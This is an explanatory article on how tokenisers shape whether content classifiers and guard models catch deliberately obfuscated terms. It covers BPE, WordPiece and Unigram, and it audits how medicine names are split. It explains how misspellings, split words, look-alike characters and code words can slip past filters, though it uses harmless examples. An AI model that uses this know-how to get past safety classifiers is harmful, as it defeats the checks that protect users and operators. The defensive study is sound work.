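# How tokenisation affects whether language-model content classifiers detect obfuscated terms

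## Content classifiers, tokenisers and obfuscated terms

A content classifier is a model that scores text on whether it belongs to a category such as abuse, spam or hazardous technical material. Online platforms run these classifiers on posts and messages, and AI companies run them on what users send to a language model and what it writes back. A classifier used in this second way is called a guard model. Most content classifiers are now language models themselves, and most language models read text as tokens rather than individual letters. A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into these tokens, which come from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A particular way of cutting a string is called a segmentation.

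Tokenisers usually keep a frequent word as one token and split a rare or misspelled word into several. An obfuscated term is a word that someone has deliberately altered so that people still understand it but a filter may miss it. Hurried typing produces similar strings unintentionally. In both cases, a classifier that learned the original word receives fragments instead, and its score depends on what it learned about those fragments and the surrounding words.

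### Three kinds of classifier

The oldest design still in common use is the fine-tuned encoder. An encoder is a language model that turns text into vectors (lists of numbers) rather than continuing it. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained the best-known one, *BERT*, at Google on about 3.3 billion words of books and English Wikipedia. They picked 15% of the tokens, hid most of those, and had the model predict the picked tokens from the words on both sides. To make a classifier, a developer adds one small layer of weights on top and continues training on labelled examples. This takes little compute. The smaller BERT has 110 million parameters, and a single Google Cloud TPU could reproduce any of the paper's fine-tuning results within an hour.

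Most guard models, by contrast, are language models that generate a verdict as text. The simplest version needs no extra training. One set-up in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) is an ordinary 8-billion-parameter chat model instructed to reply with a single word, "unsafe" if the prompt requests harmful content and "safe" if it does not. A developer who needs a score can use the probability that the model assigns to "unsafe". Other versions fine-tune the same sort of model on labelled data. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for safety evaluation, lists several current ones: Meta's Llama Guard series, OpenAI's safeguard model built on gpt-oss, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, which comes in three sizes and was trained on 1.19 million labelled prompts and responses. Further fine-tuning can make a large difference when the new labels differ from those the guard first learned. In *Separating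 Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), five classifiers had F1 scores (a combined measure of missed items and wrong flags, where 1 is perfect) of 0.11 to 0.60 before fine-tuning on the study's own data and 0.65 to 0.81 afterwards.

A linear probe needs no separate model. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers computes a vector for every token. A probe takes one of these vectors, *h*, and computes a weighted sum, *w · h + b*, which a standard function converts to a score between 0 and 1. Only *w* and *b* need training. The guard models that *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) used for comparison worked from raw text alone, without access to another model's internals. Guard models also have internal layers, and *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) took measurements at four of the 32 layers of WildGuard, an open guard model built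 on Mistral-7B.

All of these designs first pass text through a tokeniser, which the person building the classifier rarely chose. A fine-tuned encoder or guard model inherits its base model's vocabulary, and a probe inherits its host model's. Even the base model's developers may have reused an existing tokeniser. Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) note in *TokSuite* that Meta's OPT models reused GPT-2's.

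### From characters to a score

Suppose a classifier has to flag product reviews that discuss durability, and a bicycle review contains the word "Robustness". Hugging Face's *Crate tokenizers* documents a widely used open-source library that would tokenise this word in four successive steps.

1. A normaliser standardises the characters. For a lowercasing model such as the "uncased" BERT, "Robustness" becomes "robustness". This step is optional, and some tokenisers do very little here.
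2. A pre-tokeniser splits the text into words, most simply at spaces. BERT's also splits at punctuation.
3. The segmentation algorithm cuts each word into tokens from the vocabulary. BERT's gives *robust* + *ness*.
4. A post-processor adds any special tokens the model expects. For BERT these include a classification marker at the very front of the text.

Each token has an ID number, which identifies a row in a table of vectors called the embedding table. In the smaller BERT model, each row holds 768 numbers. The model adds two more vectors to the row for *robust*, one for the token's position in the text and one for which of two possible input passages it belongs to. The ID number doesn't encode spelling, so any information the model has about the letters in *robust* must come indirectly, from the contexts in which the token appeared during training.

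The vectors then pass through a stack of contextual layers, twelve in the smaller BERT. Each layer updates the vector at every position using information from all the other positions, so after a few layers the vector for *ness* also reflects the *robust* before it and the bicycle three words back. The classification marker's vector is updated in the same way. The marker's final vector, *C*, goes into the small added layer, whose weights *W* turn it into one number per label. A softmax function then converts these numbers into probabilities, softmax(*CWᵀ*). With two labels, the added layer has 2 × 768 = 1,536 weights. If the probability of "discusses durability" is 0.94 and the operator's threshold is 0.5, the system flags the review.

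A text-generating guard model differs in its final steps. In its layers, each position can use information only from earlier positions, and the model gives its verdict by predicting the token that follows the whole input. A probe takes its vector from whichever layer the developer chose.

### How tokenisers build a vocabulary and cut a word

Three algorithms produce most of the vocabularies in use. All three learn from a body of text and tend to give frequent strings their own tokens, but they differ in how they choose the entries and apply them to a new word.

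Byte-pair encoding (BPE) began as a data-compression method. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to text. The procedure starts with single characters and a mark for the end of a word. It merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new symbol, and repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the size the developer wants. In the paper's toy example, the text consists of "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". The first merges join *r* to the end-of-word mark, *l* to *o*, *lo* to *w*, and *e* to the word-final *r*. To segment a new word, the tokeniser splits it into characters and applies the merges in the same order. "Lower", which is not in the toy text, becomes *low* + *er*.

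WordPiece, the algorithm behind BERT's 30,000-token vocabulary, also builds its vocabulary by merging, but it picks the merge that most raises the likelihood of the training text, whereas BPE picks the most frequent pair. It also splits words differently. The tokeniser finds the longest vocabulary entry that matches the start of the word, removes that part, and repeats this on the remainder (Song, Salcianu and colleagues, 2020, *Fast WordPiece Tokenization*). Pieces that continue a word carry a prefix of two hash signs (left out here), so *ness* at the start of a word and *ness* in the middle of one have separate entries and vectors.

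Longest-match-first explains why some typos barely change a word's segmentation and others change it completely. *Adv-BERT* (Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of each. The typo "robustnesss" becomes *robust* + *ness* + *s*, so both original tokens survive beside an extra letter. The typo "inspird", for "inspire", has only one wrong letter near the end, but it becomes *ins* + *pi* + *rd*. The vocabulary has no entry for *inspir*, so the search falls back to a three-letter match, and none of the resulting pieces has any connection with inspiration.

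WordPiece can also fail to segment a word, in which case the entire word becomes a single "unknown" token. This happens when some part of the word matches nothing in the vocabulary. *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction* (2024) defines a subword vocabulary as one that contains every character of its alphabet, which guarantees that any string over that alphabet has a segmentation. The guarantee doesn't cover characters outside the alphabet, so one such character can remove the whole word from the classifier's input.

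Unigram, described in Kudo's *Subword Regularization* (2018), works in the opposite direction. It starts with a vocabulary much larger than needed and gives every entry a probability. In each round it drops the entries whose removal least reduces the likelihood of the training text, keeping perhaps 80% of the vocabulary and always keeping single characters. A segmentation's probability is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, and the tokeniser picks the most probable segmentation. In an invented example, *robust* has probability 10⁻⁵, *ness* 10⁻³, and *rob* and *ust* 10⁻⁵ each. The tokeniser then picks *robust* + *ness*, which scores 10⁻⁸, over *rob* + *ust* + *ness*, which scores 10⁻¹³.

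Byte-level input uses no learned vocabulary. Computers store text as bytes, each with one of 256 values, and *ByT5* (Xue, Barua and colleagues, 2021) feeds those bytes straight into the model, along with three extra IDs for special purposes. The word "robustness" is then ten units, and the typo "robustnesss" is the same ten plus one more. A typo can't break a word into unfamiliar pieces, because the pieces are always the same 256 bytes. However, the input is longer. In the multilingual web text that Xue and colleagues used, one subword token covered 4.1 bytes on average, so the byte model has about four times as many positions to process. Many subword tokenisers now use byte fallback, which keeps a learned vocabulary but includes all 256 bytes, so that an unfamiliar character becomes a few byte tokens instead of "unknown". The different kinds of input vary widely in how well they handle altered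 text.

### One string, many segmentations

A vocabulary nearly always allows more ways to split a string than the one the tokeniser returns. For example, a vocabulary of the single letters plus *robust* and *ness* allows four segmentations of "robustness", since each half can stay whole or be split into letters. If the vocabulary contained every substring, there would be 2⁹ = 512 segmentations, because a ten-letter word has nine gaps between letters and each can be split or not. The number of segmentations grows exponentially with the length of the text.

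Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, call the segmentation that the tokeniser normally returns canonical and all others non-canonical. In their example, the canonical segmentation of "revolution" is a single token, while *re* + *v* + *ol* + *ution* is non-canonical. Both spell the same word but give the model different inputs. In Kudo's table for "Hello World", for instance, *Hell* + *o* + *world* becomes the IDs 13586, 137 and 255, while *H* + *ello* + *world* becomes 320, 7363 and 255.

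Someone who types into an ordinary text box controls the string but cannot directly control how the tokeniser segments it. An obfuscated term therefore normally reaches the classifier as the canonical segmentation of a different string. Researchers can isolate the effect of tokenisation more cleanly by using a non-canonical segmentation of the original string, which changes the tokens but not the text, although this does not reproduce what users do.

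### Kinds of obfuscation

For a defender the useful way to sort alterations is by what they do to the tokens.

| Kind | Harmless example | Effect on segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelling | "robustnesss", "inspird" | Nearly always changes it, by anything from one stray piece to a complete break-up |
| Splitting or joining | "robust ness"; "bustour" for "bus tour" | Changes it, because word boundaries move |
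| Look-alike characters | a Cyrillic "а" in place of the Latin "a" | Changes it unless normalisation restores the letter |
| Sound-alikes | "nite" or "knight" for "night" | Depends on whether the new spelling is itself a known word |
| Code words | "umbrella" for a surprise party | Leaves it intact |

However, a misspelling may have its own token if it is common enough in the tokeniser's training text. Altıntaş and colleagues give "teh" as a likely example for a vocabulary built from web data. The model can then learn what that token means as it would for any other word.

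Splitting and joining words act one step earlier, at the pre-tokeniser. Most tokenisers never form a token across a word boundary, so an inserted space forces a split. Writing "robustness" as "robust ness" changes the classifier's input even if the tokeniser already split the word there, because *ness* at the start of a word has a different vocabulary entry from *ness* inside one. Joining two words removes the boundary between them, so a token can include letters from both. For example, a longest-match tokeniser may split "bustour", from "bus tour", into *bust* and *our*.

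Most readers cannot see the difference between look-alike Latin and Cyrillic letters, but a tokeniser distinguishes them because they have different character codes. Depending on its vocabulary, it splits the word around the substituted letter, produces a few byte tokens, or marks the word as unknown.

Code words pose a different problem because only the meaning changes. "Umbrella" is a common word, so the tokeniser splits it as usual and the model receives a familiar vector. Fixing the tokeniser cannot recover the intended meaning. The same is true of a sound-alike that is a real word, such as "knight". A sound-alike that is not a standard word, such as "nite", behaves like a misspelling, though a reader can at least sound it out.

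The categories also differ in how much they harm a classifier. In 2020, Sun and colleagues found that inserted characters did the least harm to a BERT sentiment classifier and mistyped characters did the most. They attributed the small effect of insertions to segmentations that hardly change. The problem persists with newer tokenisers. Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen models that differ only in their tokenisers, and found in 2026 that all of them struggled with unusual Unicode formatting.

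### Recall and false-positive rate

Two numbers describe how well a classifier does its job. Recall is the share of prohibited items that it catches:

recall = caught prohibited items ÷ all prohibited items

The false-positive rate is the share of permitted items that it wrongly flags:

false-positive rate = flagged permitted items ÷ all permitted items

Recall and the false-positive rate both depend on the classifier's threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both, so recall can always be increased by accepting more false positives, and a recall figure is of little use without the matching false-positive rate. Prohibited text is rare, which makes false positives a bigger problem. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages are prohibited. A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 90 of them but also flags 99 of the 9,900 permitted messages, so more than half of its flags are wrong.

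Real figures can be much worse. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* used Llama Guard 3, without further training, to predict from the prompt alone whether a whole exchange was unsafe. Recall was 73%, but only about 5% of the flags were correct, though Meta had not trained the model for this task. Overall accuracy is no substitute for the two rates. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that letting a model reason before its verdict improves accuracy in safety detection but can lower recall at the threshold settings that matter most in use.

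The main measure of how well a classifier handles obfuscated terms is its recall on altered text compared with its recall on the clean original, at the same threshold. The false-positive rate needs the same comparison, because harmless text also contains typos.

### Two explanations of robustness

Classifiers do catch many altered terms, and there are two explanations of how.

The first explanation is that the fragments of a misspelled word still carry a learned signal. "Robustnesss" contains the tokens *robust* and *ness*, and if training has tied *robust* to the label "discusses durability", the extra *s* will not remove that association. The classifier would not need to understand the sentence, and would react to *robust* even in unrelated text.

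The second explanation is that the model recovers the meaning from context. In "the inspird frame design survived two winters of potholes", the tokens of the misspelled word don't help, but the rest of the sentence is plainly about durability. BERT practises this sort of inference in pre-training, where it has to predict hidden tokens from their neighbours. Recognising an unseen case by its meaning is usually called semantic generalisation, and it is the only way a classifier can recognise a code word that never appeared in the training data.

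Some evidence falls between the two. Steger and colleagues cite work suggesting that models convert subword tokens into an implicit vocabulary of whole words inside their layers. A model that does this with "robustnesss" starts with the fragments' spelling and ends with something like the word's meaning.

The two explanations predict different failures. A classifier that relies on fragments of the term should fail when an alteration leaves no familiar piece, even if the rest of the sentence is revealing. If it relies on context instead, it should fail when the message is short or the surrounding words are bland, even if the term is nearly whole. But a classifier can use both for the same message. A review that contains "robustnesss" and also mentions potholes supplies both signals, and a score of 0.94 doesn't show which one produced it.

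## What a classifier learns from whole words and from fragments

Moderators label whole posts, so a label doesn't indicate which words made a post prohibited. The classifier learns this from the tokens that appear more often in one class than in the other. The tokeniser determines how posts are split into tokens, so two tokenisers can produce very different evidence from the same posts.

### How training assigns credit to tokens

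The effect is easiest to see in a classifier such as logistic regression, which gives every token a weight and adds up the weights of the tokens in a post. After each training example, the classifier compares its predicted probability with the label and shifts the weight of every token in the example in proportion to the error. A token that appears mostly in prohibited posts gains weight, while the weight of a token that appears in both classes rises and falls and ends at an intermediate value.

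Naive Bayes, a related method, gets its weights by counting. In a simple version that scores only the tokens present, and with equal class sizes, a token's weight is its log-odds:

weight = ln((prohibited posts with the token + 1) ÷ (permitted posts with the token + 1))

Adding one to each count (add-one smoothing) avoids division by zero and limits the weight of tokens seen only a few times. If a post's weights add up to more than zero, the post is more likely to be prohibited than permitted.

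In an invented example, a candle-making forum prohibits advertisements for a product called "candlemint". Its moderators have labelled 1,000 prohibited and 1,000 permitted posts. The product's name occurs in 100 of the prohibited posts and in one permitted post. If the vocabulary has a token for the whole word, its weight is

ln(101/2) = 3.92

which corresponds to a 98% probability that the post is prohibited, if nothing else in it matters.

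Suppose instead that the tokeniser splits the word into *candle* + *mint*. The piece *candle* occurs in 110 prohibited posts and 400 permitted ones, because people on this forum write about candles. The word-internal piece *mint* occurs in 105 prohibited posts and 50 permitted ones, because "peppermint" and "spearmint" also end in it. The score becomes

ln(111/401) + ln(106/51) = −1.28 + 0.73 = −0.55

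or a probability of 37%, and at a threshold of 0.5 the advertisement stays up. The posts and labels are the same as before, but the many innocent uses of *candle* now outweigh the signal from the product name.

Naive Bayes makes the problem worse because it weighs each token separately. Logistic regression fits all the weights together, so it could learn weights that put a post over the threshold only if it contains both pieces. But it ignores word order, so it would add the same two weights to a post about peppermint candles containing the same pieces.

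Modern classifiers do more than add up token weights, but a model that only adds them up can still predict how well those classifiers perform with different tokenisers. Wegmann, Nguyen and Jurgens (2025), in *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation*, trained BERT classifiers with different tokenisers and compared them with logistic regressions that used the same vocabularies. Across tokenisers, the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.86. A vocabulary that works well for logistic regression therefore tends to work well for BERT, although the correlation doesn't show that BERT also adds up token weights.

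### What attention adds

A transformer can learn a separate score for the combination of *candle* and *mint*. An attention layer can bring information from the previous position to the position of *mint*. The feed-forward layer that follows (a small network applied to each position separately) can then produce a distinctive vector whenever *mint* comes directly after *candle*. The pair occurs in the same 100 prohibited posts and one permitted post as the whole word, so its weight should also be 3.92. A model that started with the two separate weights would have to learn an extra 4.47 for the pair.

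A whole-word token provides this feature from the start, whereas a model that receives the word in pieces needs enough examples to learn it. Pre-training supplies many examples of ordinary words that have no token of their own, but few or none of a new product name or a new misspelling. For those, the classifier has to learn the feature from labelled posts or work without it.

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, estimated how much having its own token raises the probability a model assigns to a string. BPE and WordPiece add entries in ranked order until the vocabulary is full, so the study compared strings just above the cut-off with those just below it. These strings closely resemble each other, whereas frequent and rare words differ in many ways, so a jump in that probability at the cut-off is probably due to the token itself. In models with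 850 million parameters, a string's own token made its characters about 2.7 times as probable. In models under 100 million parameters, the factor was as high as 17.

Lesci and colleagues also prove that the effect would be zero in a model that predicted text perfectly, so the gap reflects imperfect learning. It was smaller in the larger models. They measured how well models predict text, so we can only infer that a classifier built on such a model has a similar gap in recall between whole and split terms.

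### How models rebuild words from pieces

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models combine pieces in this way. They report most of their results for Llama2-7B, a general text-generating model, and found similar trends in three others. They took words that have their own token, such as "cats", and split them at random into pieces, such as *ca* + *ts*. After each layer, they found the row of the embedding table closest to the vector at the last piece. If that row belonged to "cats", the model had in effect rebuilt the word.

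The match rate rose above 80% around layer 15 of 32, and 93% of the words matched in at least one layer. When the words instead had a typo (a swapped, deleted or inserted letter), the match rate peaked at about 40%, and two thirds of the words matched in at least one layer. The typo result is more relevant to obfuscated terms because the model receives different letters as well as different tokens.

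Words that never had their own token have no row in the embedding table to compare against, so they need a different test. Kaplan and colleagues took the vector at the word's last piece, inserted it into a new prompt as if it were a single token, and asked the model to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word 64% of the time. For 22.6% of the words, the model could not repeat the word with a vector from any layer.

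Another experiment suggests that models use these rebuilt words. Kaplan and colleagues split country names and asked Llama2-7B for the capitals, which it got right 88% of the time. When they deleted the feed-forward outputs that carried the country's name, in about 5% of layers, accuracy fell to 41%. Deleting the same number of outputs at random lowered it only to 74%.

*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) reports a different sign of the same process. Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into *n* + *ort* + *he* + *astern*, none of which has anything to do with north or east. The researchers trained linear probes to identify, from the vector at one position, the token there or at a nearby position. The probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers at the last piece of a multi-token word or name, but not at other positions.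 Feucht and colleagues interpret this drop as a by-product of the model replacing the pieces with a representation of the whole word.

They also tried to use this erasure to list the words that a model stores internally, with limited success. About 45% of the sequences they recovered from Llama-2-7b on Wikipedia text were multi-token words or names, but the method found fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the text. For Llama-3-8b, only 5% of the recovered sequences were words or names of this kind. The erasure is evidence of a process in these models, but these results make it impractical for checking whether a model knows a given term. The study covered only these two models.

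Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, identified which model components rebuild a word from its pieces. They compared forced splits that share a piece, such as *po* + *or*, which Llama2-7B rebuilds well, and *err* + *or*, which it rebuilds badly. In the model's second layer, copying the attention output at the last piece from the "poor" run into the "error" run moved the final vector about halfway towards "poor". In pairs that share their first piece, copying the attention output made almost no difference, and copying the feed-forward output had most of the effect. So attention passes on a signal about the earlier piece, and the feed-forward layer combines it with the last one. The two components had the same roles in all twelve models they tested, from eight families.

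The two studies disagree on the details of the feed-forward step. Kaplan and colleagues describe it as retrieving a stored word. Busigin and Pinter scaled the feed-forward output up and down and found that the quality of the result changed smoothly, with no threshold, which they take to rule out a simple lookup. For a classifier, it may matter more that recovering the word depends on the particular split, and that a recognisable fragment doesn't guarantee it. The split *ad* + *vanced* leads to nearly the same predictions as the intact word "advanced", but *advance* + *d* does not, even though it contains a familiar and closely related word, because the model continues as if *d* were the start of a new word.

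A simple probe on the early layers of Llama2-7B could also distinguish the best-rebuilt fifth of split words from the worst-rebuilt fifth, with an AUROC of 0.94 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). In principle, a developer could use a similar probe to flag badly rebuilt words for a second check. However, Busigin and Pinter needed the intact word for comparison, so they could study only words that also exist as single tokens. This excluded names and technical terms that are always split.

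All three studies examined general text-generating models, and none tested a guard model. A guard model fine-tuned from such a model inherits its layers and probably much of its ability to rebuild words from fragments. The findings are less certain to apply to BERT-style encoders, which read in both directions and so don't have to assemble a word at its last piece. In either design, a rebuilt word helps the classifier only if fine-tuning has connected it to the right label.

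### Rare and under-trained tokens

A developer who gives an important term its own token also needs to train that token. Pre-training adjusts a token's row in the embedding table mainly when the token appears. If the token almost never appears, its row stays close to its random starting value, or shrinks towards zero if the developers use weight decay, a common technique that steadily reduces weights.

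Such tokens exist because developers usually train the tokeniser separately from the model, often on a smaller dataset. GPT-2's vocabulary, for example, has an entry for "TheNitrome", a fragment of the username "TheNitromeFan". BPE also keeps the intermediate pieces of its merges, so one overrepresented name can add several useless entries to the vocabulary.

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents a method for finding these under-trained tokens from a model's weights. For models with separate input and output tables, the method ranks tokens by the length of their input vectors, since short vectors suggest little training. For models that use one table for both, it measures how closely a token's vector resembles those of tokens known to be unused. The model is then prompted to repeat each of the 2% of tokens that rank as most likely to be under-trained. A token counts as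 under-trained if the model still gives it a probability below 1%. The method typically confirmed between 0.1% and 1% of the vocabulary as under-trained.

Two of the models Land and Bartolo tested show how much the training data affects the number of under-trained tokens. The researchers confirmed only 10 in the 20-billion-parameter version of GPT-NeoX, whose developers trained the tokeniser and the model on the same dataset. OLMo 7B, which reused that tokeniser with different training data, had 178.

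These results are for models from 2024 and earlier, but later work has continued to find the problem. *From Where Words Come* (2026) reports under-trained tokens in three coding models released in 2024. In one of them, StarCoder2, 44% of these tokens came from variable names and their parts. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) provides indirect evidence that such tokens make a model sensitive to segmentation. It compared cases where a small change in segmentation greatly changed performance with cases where a large change barely affected it. The sensitive cases contained tokens with shorter vectors, as expected if some were under-trained.

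A whole-word token that was rare in training can therefore be worse than pieces. If "dogs" has its own token, the model has to learn that token from occurrences of "dogs" alone. If the tokeniser produces *dog* + *s*, as Altıntaş and colleagues point out, the model can reuse what it has learned about *dog*. Similarly, a rare technical term's own token may have a nearly random vector, while its pieces may have well-trained vectors that attention can combine.

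Under-trained tokens are also scarce in the labelled data. A token that occurs in two prohibited posts and no permitted ones has a log-odds of only ln(3/1) = 1.10, compared with 3.92 for "candlemint". Fine-tuning may also have too few examples to correct a poor vector. Land and Bartolo tested whether models could repeat tokens, so it is again an inference that under-trained tokens lower a classifier's recall.

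Developers who add terms to an existing vocabulary face the same problem. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) compared two ways of adding Estonian tokens to Llama 3's tokeniser. The naive method produced more rare tokens than continuing the BPE training on Estonian text, and left noticeably more tokens under-trained after further pre-training. A new token is therefore useful only if the model is then trained on enough text that contains it.

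The byte tokens that serve as a fallback are mostly well trained in recent models. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, examined the weights of four open models, including Qwen3.8-27B. In each, the only byte tokens still at their starting values were the 13 that can't occur in valid text. For Qwen3.8, they estimate that the median valid byte outside the basic English character set appears about 19 million times per trillion training tokens. Look-alike letters may not reach this fallback, because Cyrillic letters nearly always have vocabulary entries: in Russian text, only 0.003% of Qwen3.8's tokens were fallback bytes. If a look-alike letter still makes a classifier built on such a model less accurate, the more likely reason is the unfamiliar combination of tokens around it.

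### Sharp signals and shared signals

Suppose someone writes "candlemint" as "candelmint" in a post, which both tokenisers split into *can* + *del* + *mint*. Suppose also, for simplicity, that *can* and *del* each have a weight of zero.

With the whole-word vocabulary, the altered post loses the strong signal, and *mint* counts as evidence that the post is permitted. The 100 advertisements did not contribute to the weight of *mint*, because the tokeniser never produced that piece from the product name. Without them, *mint* occurs in 5 prohibited and 49 permitted posts, nearly all about peppermint and spearmint, so its weight is ln(6/50) = −2.12. With the split vocabulary, *mint* keeps the weight of 0.73 that it gained from the advertisements, and the classifier flags the altered post.

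| Word in the post | Score with a whole-word token | Score with two pieces |
|---|---|---|
| "candlemint" | 3.92 | −0.55 |
| "candelmint" | −2.12 | 0.73 |
| "peppermint" | −2.12 | 0.73 |

The last row shows the cost. If *pepper* also has a weight of zero, a harmless post about peppermint gets the same 0.73, a 68% probability of being prohibited, and the split-vocabulary classifier wrongly flags it. With the whole-word vocabulary the probability is 11%. In both columns the altered product name and "peppermint" have identical scores, so a classifier that relies on *mint* alone can't catch one without flagging the other. It would need the neighbouring pieces or the rest of the post to tell them apart. (The split vocabulary scores the altered name higher than the original only because the typo removed *candle*, which counted as evidence of a permitted post.)

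A term stored as a single token gives the classifier a strong signal, but changing one letter can remove it. When the term is split into fragments, the signal is weaker and also occurs in harmless words, though part of it may survive the change.

Wegmann and colleagues provide the closest test of this trade-off in classifiers. They pre-trained 110-million-parameter BERT models with BPE vocabularies of different sizes, then fine-tuned each on four standard tasks: classifying sentiment, detecting paraphrases, judging whether one text follows from another, and judging whether a text answers a question. They scored the models on the original test data and on a version with simulated typos and common misspellings.

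| Vocabulary size | Original text | Text with typos | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78.5 | 71.6 | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 80.1 | 69.8 | 10.3 |
| 32,000 | 81.7 | 68.4 | 13.3 |
| 64,000 | 81.2 | 68.3 | 12.9 |
| 128,000 | 81.4 | 67.4 | 14.0 |

The model with a 500-entry vocabulary, which splits nearly every word into short pieces, lost about half as much as the models with large vocabularies, but it was the weakest on clean text. It scored 3.2 points higher than the 32,000-entry model on text with typos and 3.2 points lower on the original text, so its average score would be higher only if more than half of the text contained typos. A platform might still prefer it if people disguise prohibited terms far more often than they misspell harmless ones.

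These numbers should be treated with some caution because Wegmann and colleagues trained one small model per tokeniser on 750 million tokens, far fewer than current models receive. Their tasks did not involve prohibited content, and random typos are milder than deliberate obfuscation. A smaller vocabulary also makes inputs longer, which may explain part of the loss on clean text.

*Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) fine-tuned HateBERT, a BERT model for abusive language, on disguised abusive Korean and measured its error rate for each kind of disguise. The error rate was 27% for changes that preserve pronunciation, 29% for visual substitutions, 35% for changes to spacing and syllable structure, and 36% for inserted symbols and emoji. The paper attributes the errors on changed spacing to disrupted token boundaries, which fits the trade-off, but it does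 not compare tokenisers to confirm this.

Both studies combine missed items and false positives in a single score, so the claim that shared pieces cause false positives in trained transformers rests on the arithmetic above. Attention may remove many of these false positives by distinguishing *candle* + *mint* from *pepper* + *mint*. A developer can test for the effect by comparing false-positive rates on permitted posts that do and don't share a piece with a prohibited term.

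## Checking how technical terms are split

Before training a classifier, a developer can check how the tokeniser splits the relevant terms. The canonical segmentation of a string never varies, so the check needs only the tokeniser and a list of terms. Technical terms need this check more than everyday words do. BERT's vocabulary, for example, comes from Wikipedia and books, where most drug names are too rare to have their own token.

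### Four measurements

For a classifier that has to recognise discussion of medicines, the list should include generic names, brand names, plurals and abbreviations. It should also include rare terms, because the well-known ones are the most likely to have their own tokens. The auditor runs each term through the exact tokeniser that the classifier uses, with the same normaliser settings, and inside a short sentence rather than alone. (Many text-generating models give a word after a space a different token from the same word at the start of a line.)

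The simplest measurement is the number of tokens per term. Averaged over all the words in a text, this number is called fertility:

fertility = number of tokens ÷ number of words

Fertility on ordinary text is a poor guide to how a tokeniser splits technical terms, because common words dominate the average. A tokeniser can average 1.3 tokens per word on a forum's posts and still split a relevant drug name into six tokens. The audit therefore calculates fertility on the term list alone.

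The share of terms that the tokeniser keeps whole shows how often the classifier can attach a label to a single token. It should be read alongside a check for under-trained tokens.

To measure how common a term's pieces are in permitted text, the auditor calculates the percentage of permitted posts that contain each piece. The piece with the lowest percentage is the most distinctive. If even that piece appears in 5% of permitted posts, no single piece identifies the term, and the classifier has to learn the combination of pieces.

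The last measurement is the change after one typo. The auditor alters one letter, runs the tokeniser again and counts the original pieces that remain:

surviving share = original pieces still present ÷ original pieces

### Seven names in three vocabularies

*Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (Gu, Tinn and colleagues, 2020) lists how three WordPiece vocabularies split common biomedical terms. BERT's vocabulary is general. SciBERT's comes from scientific papers, mostly in biomedicine and computer science, and PubMedBERT's comes only from abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. Six of the names below are medicines, and the last is a type of enzyme.

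| Name | BERT | SciBERT | PubMedBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| lithium | whole | whole | whole |
| insulin | whole | whole | whole |
| lidocaine | *lid* + *oca* + *ine* | whole | whole |
| clonidine | *cl* + *oni* + *dine* | *clon* + *idine* | whole |
| naloxone | *na* + *lo* + *xon* + *e* | *nal* + *oxo* + *ne* | whole |
| chloramphenicol | *ch* + *lor* + *amp* + *hen* + *ico* + *l* | *chlor* + *amp* + *hen* + *icol* | whole |
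| acetyltransferase | *ace* + *ty* + *lt* + *ran* + *sf* + *eras* + *e* | *acetyl* + *transferase* | whole |

PubMedBERT's perfect record is partly due to the choice of terms, since Gu and colleagues picked common ones to illustrate the advantage of their vocabulary. PubMedBERT does split rarer words. Jiménez Gutiérrez, Sun and Su (2023) report in *Biomedical Language Models are Robust to Sub-optimal Tokenization* that it splits "nephroblastoma", a kidney cancer, into *nephr* + *oblastoma*, and "neuromodulation" into *neuromod* + *ulation*.

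These lists contain only correct spellings, but the longest-match rule determines the result for one kind of typo, a missing last letter. At each step the tokeniser has the same candidates as before, except those that used the missing letter, so every piece but the last stays the same. BERT's tokeniser therefore splits "naloxon" into *na* + *lo* + *xon*, which are three of the four original pieces. PubMedBERT's single token for "naloxone" is too long to match the misspelt word, so none of the original tokenisation remains. The same reasoning gives the last row of this table for all seven names.

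| Measurement | BERT | SciBERT | PubMedBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per term | 3.6 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Terms kept whole | 2 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Average surviving share, last letter missing | 54% | 35% | 0% |

Doubling the last letter gives the opposite result. Unless its vocabulary contains the misspelling, PubMedBERT's tokeniser splits "naloxonee" into *naloxone* and *e*, so the original token survives. A single-token term always scores 0% or 100% for any one typo, so an audit should try several kinds of typo at several positions and average the results. The auditor has to run the tokeniser for most of these typos, because a wrong letter in the middle of a word can change where the rest of the word is split.

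BERT also has the problem of sharing pieces between different words. The *lid* in "lidocaine" is the same vocabulary entry as the ordinary word "lid", so posts about saucepans and jars affect its vector and its weight. Chemical names also share pieces with one another. *ChEmbed* (Shiraee Kasmaee, Khodadad and colleagues, 2025) reports that BERT splits "chlorofluorocarbon", a type of refrigerant, into *ch* + *lor* + *of* + *lu* + *oro* + *carbon*. The first two pieces are also the first two of the antibiotic chloramphenicol. The painkiller acetaminophen (*ace* + *tam* + *ino* + *ph* + *en*) shares the pair *ph* + *en* with "nitrophenylphosphate", a laboratory chemical.

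### Shorter inputs

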